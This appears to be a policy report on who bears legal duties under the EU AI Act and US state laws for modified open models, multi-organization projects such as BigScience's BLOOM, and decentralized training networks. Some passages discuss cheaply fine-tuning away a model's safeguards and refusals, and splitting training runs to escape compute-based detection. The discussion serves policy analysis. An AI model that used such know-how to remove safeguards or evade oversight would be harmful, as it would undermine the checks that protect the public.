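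Ordinary training can create a similar gap. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so that about 11% more compute would take it past 10^25. The original developer must notify the Commission if it does that extra training. But if an outsider does it, the outsider is far below the one-third threshold and the original developer has done nothing new. The Commission could still decide that the outsider had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but its rules for modifiers don't address this case.

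The guidelines also don't settle what happens when one person makes many small changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep a running total in case the changes add up to a third of the original training compute. The question is even harder when different people modify a model in turn. If three people each added 30% to the training compute of the version they had downloaded, the final model would have more than twice the original training compute (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2), but possibly none of them would count as a new provider.

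### Duties above the line

A modifier that crosses the threshold is normally responsible only for its changes, not the whole model. According to the European Commission, it must document those changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the modifier releases the result under a qualifying open licence, the documentation and representative requirements should not apply, as is the case for any other open provider.

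The data summary would still be required, and regulators have started asking about it. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 went to companies that had not published adequate summaries or taken part in informal talks. A university that had trained somebody else's model on five trillion more tokens would be wise to have a summary ready.

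The duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, including evaluation. A university is unlikely to trigger this by accident, because its fine-tuning would have to use more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of what the Swiss team used for Apertus.

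Developers whose fine-tuning stays below the threshold can still have some duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the provider of an AI system and the provider of the model inside it can be different parties. A university that builds a lightly tuned model into a tutoring chatbot may therefore be responsible for the chatbot but not the model.

### Who documents the smaller changes

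It is unclear who should document a modification that falls below the one-third threshold. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible for the documentation, even though it did not make the change and the modifier has no duty to tell the provider about it. The firm recommends solving this by contract, which can require licensees to report modifications, allow audits and pay for updated disclosures.

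This would work for a company with a dozen paying customers. The Apertus team doesn't know who has its files, and Orrick warns that a developer who adds such terms to an open licence could lose its open-source exemption. The exemption reduces the problem, because an open developer doesn't have to keep technical documentation current. But it doesn't help someone who downloads a copy of a copy and wants to know what is in it.

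Orrick also suggests an exception, drawn from the EU's product-law handbook, under which a modifier who markets the model under its own name becomes responsible for it. Taken literally, this would nearly abolish the one-third rule, because people usually upload fine-tuned models from their own accounts. The Commission's more specific wording, that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, seems the better guide.

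There is often little documentation to pass on anyway. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a model card, but only 376 had any safety-specific fields. Safety sections often warned in general terms that a model might produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the conditions in which safeguards had failed. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

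The most serious omission for modified models is what Chae and colleagues call "hidden heritage". Developers often shape a model with another model's answers or feedback but rarely disclose this in a standard form, so users can't tell whether the way a model refuses requests came from its own developer or from one further upstream. Usage policies can also be missing from a model's documentation. Alibaba has announced one for its Qwen models, which made up about a fifth of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

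These figures come from a single date, so they don't measure how much information disappears each time someone re-releases a model. Information could disappear when a modifier uploads new files and writes a new card. If the card omits the original test results, the next user may never learn of them. Copying the results into the new card can be worse, because they may no longer be accurate. For example, the refusal scores for Apertus 1.5 would badly mislead someone who downloaded a version that a hobbyist had trained to refuse less.

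### Small changes with large effects

The compute used to modify a model is a fair guide to how much new material the modification could teach it, but a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model has become. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that can defeat a model's safeguards with little compute. Further training can also add a specialized ability, a risk that OpenAI tested for in gpt-oss.

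artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* accepts that the threshold may be insufficient for changes that substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks with little compute. It replies that the threshold is only indicative, and that the overriding question is whether the change was significant.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because removing refusals barely changes a model's generality or capabilities. The only remaining ground for calling the modifier a provider is systemic risk, which the Act defines as specific to the most capable models. Someone could therefore probably strip every safeguard from a model like Apertus and publish the result without becoming a provider, even if the Commission ignored compute.

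With a systemic-risk model, the Commission could argue much more convincingly that the change was significant. But the modifier would then owe the same duties as a large AI company. The Commission seems very unlikely to pursue a hobbyist on that basis, because it took the opposite position in its published FAQ.

How bad this gap is depends on whom one is worried about. A person planning a crime won't publish a training-data summary, even if the law requires one. The more realistic concern is a well-meaning hobbyist who finds refusals irritating and uploads an unrestricted version, which people with no technical skill can then download. Even if the law treated this hobbyist as the provider of an ordinary model, it would not require any safety test, so lowering the one-third threshold would achieve very little.

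### The Commission's reasons, and the alternatives

The European Commission has a reasonable case for its rule. Regulators and companies that build on a model may need to know about changes on that scale. A modifier who uses so much compute has probably also used a lot of new data, and the ordinary duties mostly concern copyright and training data. For systemic-risk models, the Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. It concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion today, but expects the number to grow.

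The European Commission also argues in its *General FAQ* that, for the sake of innovation, the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. A compute-based rule is also practical, because anyone can estimate a project's compute use before starting and doesn't need a testing laboratory to find out whether the law applies.

A capability trigger would lose that advantage. It would make modifiers responsible if their change gave the model a dangerous new ability, however little compute it took. This matches the risk much better, and it is close to the Commission's existing "significant change" test. But hobbyists would have to run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether the law required such evaluations. A trigger based on purpose might be easier to apply, because people generally know whether they set out to remove safeguards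 or train a model on hacking. It would also cover security researchers who do these things for good reasons, so it would need an exception for models they don't publish.

Another possibility is to extend the limited duties to smaller modifications. Anyone who published a modified model could be asked to name the original, describe the new data and state whether the changes affected its safeguards. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that covers a model's heritage, where its safety training came from and how it behaves when tested. A conscientious hobbyist could document the first two in perhaps an hour. This would not prevent misuse, but it would give the next user or an outside tester a starting point.

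The best alternative for modifications that use little compute is to make the original developer test for them before release. The Commission's reasoning supports this. If a developer can't foresee the effects of a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute, it may well be able to foresee those of a very small one, and removing refusals is about as foreseeable as a modification can be. One careful test by the original developer would also protect people better than duties on thousands of modifiers, most of whom a regulator would never find.

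EU law may already require providers of systemic-risk models to test modified versions of them. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists "the possibility of removing safeguards" among the factors the AI Act recognizes as influencing systemic risk, and providers must assess such risks. A developer that published weights after testing only the unmodified model would have trouble explaining why it ignored that factor.

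One objection is cost, since the developer might be a university, which would have to pay to anticipate what strangers might do to its model. This is a good reason to limit the duty to modifications that are cheap and predictable. A university can remove a model's refusals and repeat the main tests, as the Apertus team has shown.

### Modifications under US state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no one-third rule. Gluck explains that the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations includes both the original training run and any later modifications. The laws apply to anyone who has "trained" such a model, and fine-tuning is a kind of training.

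Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a student spends an evening fine-tuning it. The modified model is over the threshold, and on a broad reading the student has trained it. The student would then be a frontier developer and would have the basic reporting duties, but would face no fine for ignoring them.

The broad reading would be worse for a wealthy private university. If its employees did the same work, one evening of fine-tuning could make the university a large frontier developer, with all the heavier duties.

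This is probably not what the laws mean. Gluck summarizes California's definition of a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model for which "the person intends to use" at least 10^26 operations. That wording ties the threshold to the compute that the person supplies, which for the student is almost nothing. The clause on modifications is also obviously aimed at companies, which could otherwise stop just below 10^26, call the rest of the training a modification and avoid the law. A university lawyer should still want confirmation, which New York's regulator could provide through its power to make rules.

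The narrow reading also leaves gaps. If one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated developer adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither has used 10^26 operations, so no one may owe even the basic report. It would also let a company buy a frontier model from an exempt New York university, fine-tune it lightly and publish nothing about it.

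## Who is the developer when many organizations train a model together?

When several organizations train a model together, EU regulators will usually hold the coordinator responsible. For BLOOM, that probably means Hugging Face, which helped start the project, had up to 45 people working on it full-time and had the final say. A group with no company behind it is harder to regulate because its coordinator may have no money, no contracts with the other members and no power to delay a release.

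Who counts as the developer still matters for BLOOM. If the AI Act covers the model, someone must have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data ready by 2 August 2027, about five years after the workshop that built BLOOM ended.

### The coordinator rule

Under the Act, a provider is an individual, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. This definition is easy to apply to a single developer. One of the European Commission's listed examples covers joint projects. If a collaboration has different people or organizations develop a model for it and then publishes the model, the provider is "usually the coordinator", but it may be the collaboration itself, depending on the case.

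The Commission doesn't define a coordinator or explain when the collaboration itself would count as the provider instead. Under its rules on modified models, the Commission may consider who controls the weights when deciding whether the original provider or someone else made a modification. The same test would make sense for a joint project, because whoever controls the finished weights can delay their release.

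The rule works best when the coordinator is an established institution. Many volunteer groups have no legal personality, meaning that they cannot own property, sign contracts or be sued in their own name. Such a group therefore cannot hire an outside tester itself. The words "other body" may be broad enough to make it a provider, but someone else would still have to pay any fine.

A coordinator needs contracts to make members hand over records of the training data or wait for test results, and it needs a budget to do any missing work itself. Because an individual can be a provider, the duty could in theory fall on a doctoral student who only organized the meetings.

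### Who ran BigScience?

BigScience began with conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, according to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022). GENCI is the French body behind the Jean Zay supercomputer, which IDRIS operates. Members of Hugging Face's science team and of the French research community applied for 5 million hours of computing time in February 2021, according to BigScience's *Short history*. GENCI awarded the grant.

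BigScience called itself a research workshop and seems never to have been incorporated. Its members joined through an online form and signed a code of conduct, according to the project's *Participants*. They either volunteered or had an agreement with their employer.

BigScience's *Organisation* describes how the project divided authority. Wolf was the general chair. All the participants, about 260 at the time, sat on a scientific steering committee that could give only non-binding advice. A smaller committee represented the supercomputer's stakeholders and could veto, by a two-thirds vote, decisions about how the project used the machine and what data passed through it. This smaller committee could probably have halted training, but its veto did not cover the release of finished weights.

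It is less clear who held the training data. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022), from the project's data group, proposed a system for managing the data across several countries. BigScience also drafted a template contract between the institutions that supplied texts and those that would host them. Neither document establishes who was legally responsible for the finished collection.

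BLOOM's weights appeared on Hugging Face's website under an account in BigScience's name. The licence published by BigScience (2022) is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", a group that eventually numbered more than 1,000. It disclaims the contributors' liability to users as far as the law allows. The disclaimer would not stop a regulator from enforcing the AI Act, and would not necessarily stop a claim by a victim who had never accepted the licence.

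### Who was BLOOM's provider?

There are four main candidates:

| Candidate | Could a regulator hold it to a duty? | Did it develop the model? | Did it publish the model under its own name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, it is a company | Yes, with others | No, but it coordinated the project |
| GENCI, IDRIS and the CNRS | Yes, they are public bodies | They supplied computing and technical help | No |
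| The working groups | Only through their members | Each did part of the work | No |
| BigScience itself | Perhaps, as an "other body" | Yes | Yes |

Hugging Face fits best as the provider because it ran the project. Even the working groups' discussions mostly took place on its Slack workspace. The company also hosted the files, but that alone would not be enough to make it the provider.

Hugging Face could reply that it did not publish BLOOM under its own name. That reply relies on a fair reading of the Act's definition, but the Commission's rule would achieve little if coordinators could avoid it by publishing under the group's name.

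Hugging Face could also argue that the release was not commercial. BigScience's *How to join* told applicants that the workshop did not aim to provide production-ready models. This argument would be stronger coming from a university, because Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. A BigScience participant also told Linåker and colleagues that lessons from the project had shaped the company's website and software.

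The French public bodies have a weaker connection to the release. A public body that had commissioned BLOOM and published it would be the provider, but GENCI awarded computing time to researchers who had applied for it. Requena and Lavallée did help conceive the project, and IDRIS staff supported the training, so the public bodies were more than distant funders. GENCI also called BigScience a "consortium" in its announcement, which suggests closer formal ties than "workshop" does. But if technical help alone made a supercomputing centre the provider, centres would have a good reason to offer less of it.

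The 30 working groups did much of the work, but no single group could publish the model. If an evaluation group had found a dangerous ability, it would have had to persuade Hugging Face to act.

BigScience best fits the words "under its own name". However, the workshop is over, so a regulator that treated it as the provider would have nobody to hold to the 2027 deadline. Hugging Face is therefore the most practical choice as well as the most likely one.

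### How open projects make decisions

Akiki and colleagues, who include Wolf and other Hugging Face staff, describe BigScience as making decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, members were supposed to address every concern raised by anyone affected by a decision or with relevant expertise. Hugging Face could still have had the final say, since a group can seek agreement on most things and need someone to settle the rest. A project's description of its own culture is therefore a poor guide to who could stop a release.

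Linåker and colleagues asked 17 developers from 14 open projects how they worked together. They found five kinds of organization:

| Kind of project | Example | Who makes the main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company |
| One research institute | Ai2's Olmo | The institute, with influence from donors and partners |
| Several research institutes | OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a joint agreement |
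| Volunteers backed by a nonprofit | EleutherAI | A core team at or close to the nonprofit |
| Volunteers backed by a company | BigScience | The community, with the company sometimes having the final say |

Even projects with thousands of contributors usually had a small group in charge. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 100 active members and more than 3,500 passive ones in its online community, but its founders make the critical decisions about training its Bielik models.

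Most projects seem to have a coordinator, which is encouraging for a rule based on that role. But Linåker and colleagues chose mature projects and began their search with the 250 most-downloaded models that met their criteria, so leaderless projects were less likely to get into the sample. The study also had only 17 interviews and relies on one person's account for most of the projects.

### EleutherAI and formal consortia

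EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, about a year before it became a nonprofit. The model was probably too small for the AI Act to cover. If it had been larger, regulators would have had to decide whether the developer was an online community, the people who wrote the paper or the cloud company that supplied the chips. The leading authors would probably have been the best match, which could worry people who train models as a hobby.

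EleutherAI is now a nonprofit, so regulators have an obvious organization to contact, but incorporation doesn't settle who is responsible for every model. Volunteers can organize independent projects on EleutherAI's Discord server, and staff sometimes ask the person who suggested an official project to lead it. If a volunteer led the development of a model that EleutherAI published under its own name, the nonprofit would probably be the provider. If a separate group developed a model and used the server only to talk, EleutherAI could reasonably deny responsibility.

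A consortium with a grant agreement is easier to assess. OpenGPT-X brought together 10 German organizations, led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, which is the natural provider under the Commission's rule. The grant agreement set each partner's role, so everyone knew from the start that TU Dresden, a university, would test the model. OpenEuroLLM, a larger EU-funded project, also has a named coordinator, Charles University in Prague.

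A regulator could also easily contact the Swiss institutions behind Apertus. Still, a grant agreement can divide the work without specifying who may refuse a release. Partners need to settle that separately, preferably before one of them promises its funder a finished model.

### Naming a responsible body before training

The simplest reform would be to require members to name one legal entity as the provider before the main training run. This would remove most of the uncertainty in the Commission's case-by-case approach. It would also fit the timetable for systemic-risk models, since the provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

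To carry out its duties, the body should at least control the finished weights, be able to demand information from other members and have the right to delay the release. It would also need money and time set aside for testing. According to Akiki and colleagues, BigScience had a fixed slot on the supercomputer, so its groups had to do work in parallel that they would have preferred to do in sequence. A project on that kind of schedule could easily skip testing left until the last week.

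The drawback is that nobody may want to be the coordinator. A university would be sensible to refuse the risk of a €15 million fine for a model built mostly by others. The members might then create an association with no money and name it as coordinator instead. Requiring the main partners to share the cost of testing would help, because the coordinator would no longer bear it alone.

### Holding members jointly liable

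Under joint liability, a regulator or victim could pursue any responsible member for the full amount, and that member could then try to recover a share from the others. EU data-protection law applies a similar rule to compensation when several organizations are responsible for the same harmful use of personal data. The Commission's guidelines on AI models do not cover liability under other laws, so identifying a model's provider does not determine who must compensate anyone the model harms.

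An underrated advantage of joint liability is that it could make organizations more willing to coordinate a project. Under the current rule, an organization can reduce its risk by letting somebody else coordinate. If all the main partners were liable anyway, coordinating would add little risk and give an organization more control over the outcome, so a cautious university might even prefer to be in charge.

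Holding every member liable could make people refuse to take part. BigScience's 30 working groups covered subjects from engineering to law. A linguist who had helped choose texts in one language should not be liable because the model could help someone design a weapon. It would also be hard to decide who counted as a member. BigScience had more than 1,000 participants, but Akiki and colleagues' map of where they lived covers only 308 people in 38 countries who had at least one traced contribution.

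Limiting joint liability to organizations that signed an agreement, supplied a large share of the resources or could block the release would deal with most of this. Claimants would still tend to pursue the richest partner, which might be a public research body with little influence over the model. Compensation after a disaster is also no substitute for testing, so joint liability would be useful mainly if it made partners agree in advance on who would test the model.

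### Creating an open-source steward

The EU has already created a role with lighter duties for organizations that support open-source software. Its Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, defines an "open-source software steward" as a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. A software foundation is the typical example.

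A steward must have a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with regulators and show them its documentation on request. It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It must also report severe security incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. Regulators can order a steward to correct its failings, but they cannot fine it.

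The AI Act has no equivalent role. A version for AI could require a steward to publish a testing policy, keep records of the tests and answer regulators' questions. Of the three approaches, this is the least likely to deter volunteer coordinators, because the work is manageable and a mistake would not bankrupt anyone.

But software stewards can help developers distribute a repair after someone finds a flaw, whereas nobody can repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An AI steward would therefore need duties before release, including running basic dangerous-capability tests, and the power to withhold the weights. The exemption from fines would tempt companies to release models through friendly nonprofits. Legislators could limit the exemption to stewards that are independent of any company with a commercial interest in the model, and withdraw it from a steward that knowingly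 skipped a required test.

The best arrangement would probably combine all three ideas. Members would name a steward before training, and the main partners would share the cost of testing. If the members named nobody, the main partners would be jointly liable. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have had a fairly easy choice when it helped apply for time on the Jean Zay supercomputer in 2021. It could have accepted a defined role with limited risk, or started the project knowing it would be liable anyway.

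## Who answers for a model trained by a decentralized network?

At present, a company usually answers for a model trained by a decentralized network. Prime Intellect organized the training of INTELLECT-1, Nous Research did the same for Consilience, and Covenant AI for Covenant-72B. Each company chose its model's design and training data, so a regulator could treat it as the coordinator, much as the EU would in a consortium. Responsibility is less clear when a network's organizer has left or the network never had one. US courts have allowed lawsuits against groups of token holders with no company behind them, so such a network could still be sued, but a court could not recall a model that every participant had already copied.

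### How the training works

Chips in a data centre constantly exchange updates over links that can be a thousand times faster than the internet connections between distant participants. Decentralized training became practical when researchers found ways to exchange far less data. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which a Google DeepMind team published in 2023.

Each participant begins a round with the same copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others. It then calculates how far its weights have moved and sends that change to the network. The software averages everyone's changes and updates the shared model:

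participant's change = old weights − participant's new weights

new shared weights = old weights − α × average change

α controls the size of the update. If α is 1, the new shared model is the average of the participants' models. DiLoCo also takes into account the direction of earlier updates. All participants start the next round from the new shared model.

INTELLECT-1's participants trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges of data, and rounded each number they sent to 8 bits. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, these two measures cut traffic 400-fold. An exchange typically took less than two minutes when all the machines were in the United States and about eight minutes when they were spread around the world.

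Covenant-72B used a successor to DiLoCo called SparseLoCo. Out of every 4,096 changes, a participant sends only the 64 largest. Each one takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, whereas sending all of them uncompressed would take 32 bits each:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The update is therefore about 146 times smaller. The participant saves most of what it left out and adds it to the next update. Lidin and colleagues report that each 20 minutes of training was followed by an exchange that took about 70 seconds, on connections no faster than a good home broadband line.

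An open network also has to deal with strangers who send useless updates or copy someone else's to collect the reward. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, in which a computer called a validator measures the model's error before and after applying a participant's update, both on a little of the text assigned to that participant and on text that wasn't. If the update helps more with the unassigned text, the participant gets a negative score, because it probably didn't do its own work.

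The validator then picks up to 20 updates for the round. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates each round, and 17 of these went into the model. Gauntlet rewards updates that reduce the model's error, so it measures whether an update is useful but not whether it makes the model more dangerous.

### Who holds the weights

A large company can use similar methods to train one model across several of its own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls this "distributed" training and gives GPT-4.5 as an example. It uses "decentralised" only for training on community-provided computers with no central coordinator. The distinction is useful because using five data centres instead of one doesn't make a company harder to identify. But the paper's example of decentralised training, INTELLECT-1, had a central coordinator, Prime Intellect.

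Outsiders lend their computers to a company-run network such as INTELLECT-1's, and the company decides who can join. Anyone with suitable hardware can join an open network such as Covenant-72B's and earn cryptocurrency tokens. Participants in both kinds of network hold the whole model while they train it, so any of them could keep a copy.

Some newer designs give each participant only part of the model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a design where each worker holds a single block of layers, plus a shared component that turns text into numbers. The experiments were small, and the one over the public internet used three machines. A test at 75.8 billion parameters covered running a model, not training it. The design saves memory but does not seem intended to keep the model secret. Workers could presumably rebuild the model by pooling their blocks.

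### Who ran the three networks

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the data and architecture | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
| Ran the coordinating software | Prime Intellect, apparently | A program on the Solana blockchain, designed by Nous | A validator on the Bittensor blockchain, whose operator is unclear |
| Could halt the run | Prime Intellect | The program, automatically, and probably Nous | Probably Covenant AI |
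| Published the weights | Prime Intellect | Participants, on Hugging Face | Covenant AI |

Prime Intellect's control is the easiest to see. Thirty contributors, some using online pseudonyms, supplied computers, but the company's team managed the training run. When four of 12 machines dropped out at once, the team resumed training from a saved copy of the model. After the main training, Prime Intellect and the company Arcee AI did 16 fine-tuning runs, another eight runs to match human preferences, and 16 mergers of the resulting models. They could have tested the finished chat model before releasing it.

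Psyche, the network that Nous built for Consilience, looks more independent. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that its coordinator is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The coordinator keeps the list of participants, assigns the training data and pauses the run if too few participants remain. Nous's later *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the network's runs as having "no human intermediary".

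That description fits only the routine work. People at Nous chose Consilience's architecture and three public datasets, and dropped some less common languages. According to OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution*, Nous also had to approve the first computing providers. The blockchain was a company decision too, and much of the research team initially opposed it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). When Nous wanted to move on from Consilience, it announced which models Psyche would train next.

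Nous would still have had trouble withholding Consilience, because versions of it were already public during training. Psyche divides training into periods called epochs, and selected participants upload the model to Hugging Face after each one. Outsiders could test these versions before training ended. The version that Lidin and colleagues evaluated was under the Psyche Foundation's name, so a regulator could contact that organization too.

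Covenant AI let anyone join the network but kept control of the training. For example, its team reduced α, a training setting, from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled. The company then fine-tuned the chat version itself, outside the network, on 14.8 billion tokens. It could have tested and withheld that version, whatever participants did with their copies of the original model.

Covenant-72B was built on Bittensor, a network with its own leaders. In April 2026, a month after the model's report appeared, Covenant AI left the network, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that three people managed the digital keys for network upgrades, and that Dare said Steeves effectively controlled the group.

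Steeves denied that he could cut off Covenant AI's token payments, and said he had only sold tokens like any other holder. But The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) noted that he did not answer the claim about the upgrade keys. Even without deciding who was right, a regulator could see that a few people had considerable power over the network.

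Some of these organizers also have substantial funding. By 2025, Nous had raised about $50 million and Prime Intellect about $20 million, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Requiring such companies to test their models would be much like requiring any other start-up to do so.

### If the organizer leaves

Steeves responded to Covenant AI's departure by predicting that its parts of Bittensor would become the first to run "headless". If a headless network trained a model above the legal thresholds, the software would be public, participants would come and go, and no company would claim the result. A regulator might look to the people who wrote the software, those who supplied computers, the token holders, the site that hosted the weights or the first company to use the model.

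Authors who only published a general method are a poor choice to answer for a model trained with it. The DeepMind team behind DiLoCo, for example, should not answer for every model that strangers train with that method. Authors who can still change the software, or who choose the data for a particular training run, have a much closer connection to the model.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) shows why continuing control matters. The US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use its power over foreign property to sanction smart contracts that nobody could alter, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The court left it to Congress to update the law.

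The ruling concerned the meaning of "property" in one sanctions statute, so it does not make software developers immune. US prosecutors had separately brought criminal charges against two of Tornado Cash's founders. The case is also a poor fit for AI training, because Tornado Cash could keep doing the same job without anyone's help, whereas people had to step in during the training of both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Bittensor's three key holders could also alter it. Legislators should therefore place the testing duty on people and specify what happens if nobody can change the code.

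Computing contributors seem more responsible, since the model would not exist without them, but one contributor may supply a single machine for a week and know little about what the finished model can do. Contributors can also be hard to find. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B by their blockchain identities, which people can transfer to one another. A duty to test could reasonably cover someone who supplied a large share of the computing and knew what the run was for, but it should not cover everyone who lent a machine, especially those who had no say over the release.

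### Lawsuits against token holders

Many networks let token holders vote on changes, an arrangement called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Two federal court rulings in California suggest that a DAO can't avoid the law simply by not registering as a company.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued a DAO that ran an unregistered trading platform. The founders had transferred the platform from their company to the DAO and told their community that the move would protect it from regulators. In 2022 the court let the agency deliver its legal papers through the website's chat box and an online forum, and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. In 2023 the court fined the DAO $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

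The case is an encouraging precedent for regulators because it dealt with an online group that had no address or directors. But nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the court ruled by default and tested the arguments less than usual. The judgment was also against the DAO itself, not each token holder. The agency had counted people who voted with their tokens as members, and one of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage people from taking part in governance.

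*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) comes closer to making individual holders pay. Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards and takes a share. An investor who had lost money on its tokens sued under securities law. The judge decided that, if the investor's allegations were true, the DAO was a general partnership under California law and three investment firms that helped run it were partners. He dismissed the claims against a fourth firm because the allegations about its role were insufficient.

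Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so a similar ruling about an AI network could make wealthy investors liable. However, this early ruling decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the allegations were true. A partnership must also be a for-profit business. A token network that sells access to its models might qualify, but a group of volunteers who give their model away probably wouldn't.

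The most useful idea in the two cases is that active participation matters more than owning a token, though neither case concerned AI or a duty to test anything. If legislators apply this idea to AI, they should protect people who vote against releasing a dangerous model, because otherwise a worried token holder would be safest not voting.

### Hosting sites and the first company to use the model

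A hosting site is easy to find, and it can delete a file or refuse to accept it. Psyche relies on Hugging Face to store its models between epochs. But the EU does not treat a site as a model's provider merely because it hosts the model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site can be liable for illegal material that it knows about and fails to remove, but it has no general duty to monitor uploads. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over what their users post, but it is unclear how courts would apply it to dangerous model weights.

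Making hosting sites run the tests would be a mistake. Hugging Face would have to examine a huge number of models, and smaller sites couldn't afford the testing. Sites could instead be required to ask anyone uploading a very large model for a test report and the name of a responsible person. A site could check the model's size from its files, but it would have to rely on the uploader for the number of training tokens, and therefore for the amount of compute used. Participants who disliked the rule could share the file directly with one another, so the rule would reduce casual access but wouldn't stop a determined network.

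The first company to build a product on the model would also be easy to identify, and it would have customers and revenue. It could test the model for its intended uses, but only after the weights were public, when criminals could already use them. If only the first company had to test the model, each company would have a reason to let another go first. Every business that deploys an ownerless model should answer for its own product, but that does not replace testing before release.

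In a network with no central leadership, the fairest people to hold responsible are therefore those who can change the protocol, operate its validators or direct the training. If there are no such people, the law has no good alternative.

### Can decentralized training defeat compute thresholds?

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a developer might avoid identity checks by splitting a training run between several data centres, so that it was not a large customer at any one of them. He wrote the piece soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made data centres check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. Ball thought developers could conceivably divide a run among thousands of places if the technique worked very well, but he considered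 it unlikely that training would ever spread to millions of personal devices. He did not know whether a run could be split across different companies' data centres, though he expected progress because nearly everyone in AI stood to gain from it.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called such fears overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could track their chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who split up their work. Building many secret data centres would be expensive and require conspicuous fibre-optic cables. The article's main caveat was that reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out because it needs less communication than pretraining.

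*Distributed and Decentralised Training* takes a position between the two. It describes splitting a training run as a real risk and notes that participants who communicate only once every 38 minutes produce little suspicious traffic. But it predicts that the largest companies will stay ahead, because the new methods reduce the need for fast connections but not for chips.

Heim and Pilz are probably right about the most advanced models, but the argument about cables has weakened for smaller ones. Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections by an average of 17 contributors, each with at least eight chips. At the same efficiency, about 350 such contributors, with roughly 2,800 chips in total, could have reached the EU's 10^25 threshold in the same time. A leading AI company owns far more chips than that, and no single contributor would stand out.

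However, the EU and the American states count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting up a run does not change the legal total. Ball's argument is about whether a government can detect the run. An open network does little to hide its run, since it has to advertise for participants. INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard, and Covenant-72B's participants appeared on a blockchain, so a regulator could easily have learned about either run. If a network had no one in charge, the regulator would have trouble finding someone to give an order to.

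### Could a network with no off switch be safer?

*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues that decentralized training would reduce the risks of frontier AI, partly by making new forms of governance possible. The position paper describes a model divided among many independent computers.

The case for decentralized networks is strongest if the main danger is a powerful company or government misusing AI. No single owner could secretly turn a shared model against everyone else, and a country or company that relied on it wouldn't have to fear losing access. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* warns that centralization creates points of control that somebody could capture. A model that stays divided across the network might also be safer than an ordinary open-weight one, because outsiders would have to use it through the network and could not download it and strip out its safeguards.

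But the same features are a serious weakness if the model is dangerous or criminals are using it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that running an open-weight model on a large scale still takes specialized computers, usually in data centres that a government can find. A true peer-to-peer network could remove the government's last opportunity to intervene.

Shared ownership also doesn't guarantee shared control. In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger argues that organizations with many owners tend either to become unable to decide anything or to fall under the control of a small, motivated group. His claim that training over the internet effectively does not work is wrong at the scale of Covenant-72B, but his point about governance is good. Dare complained that this kind of capture had already happened at Bittensor.

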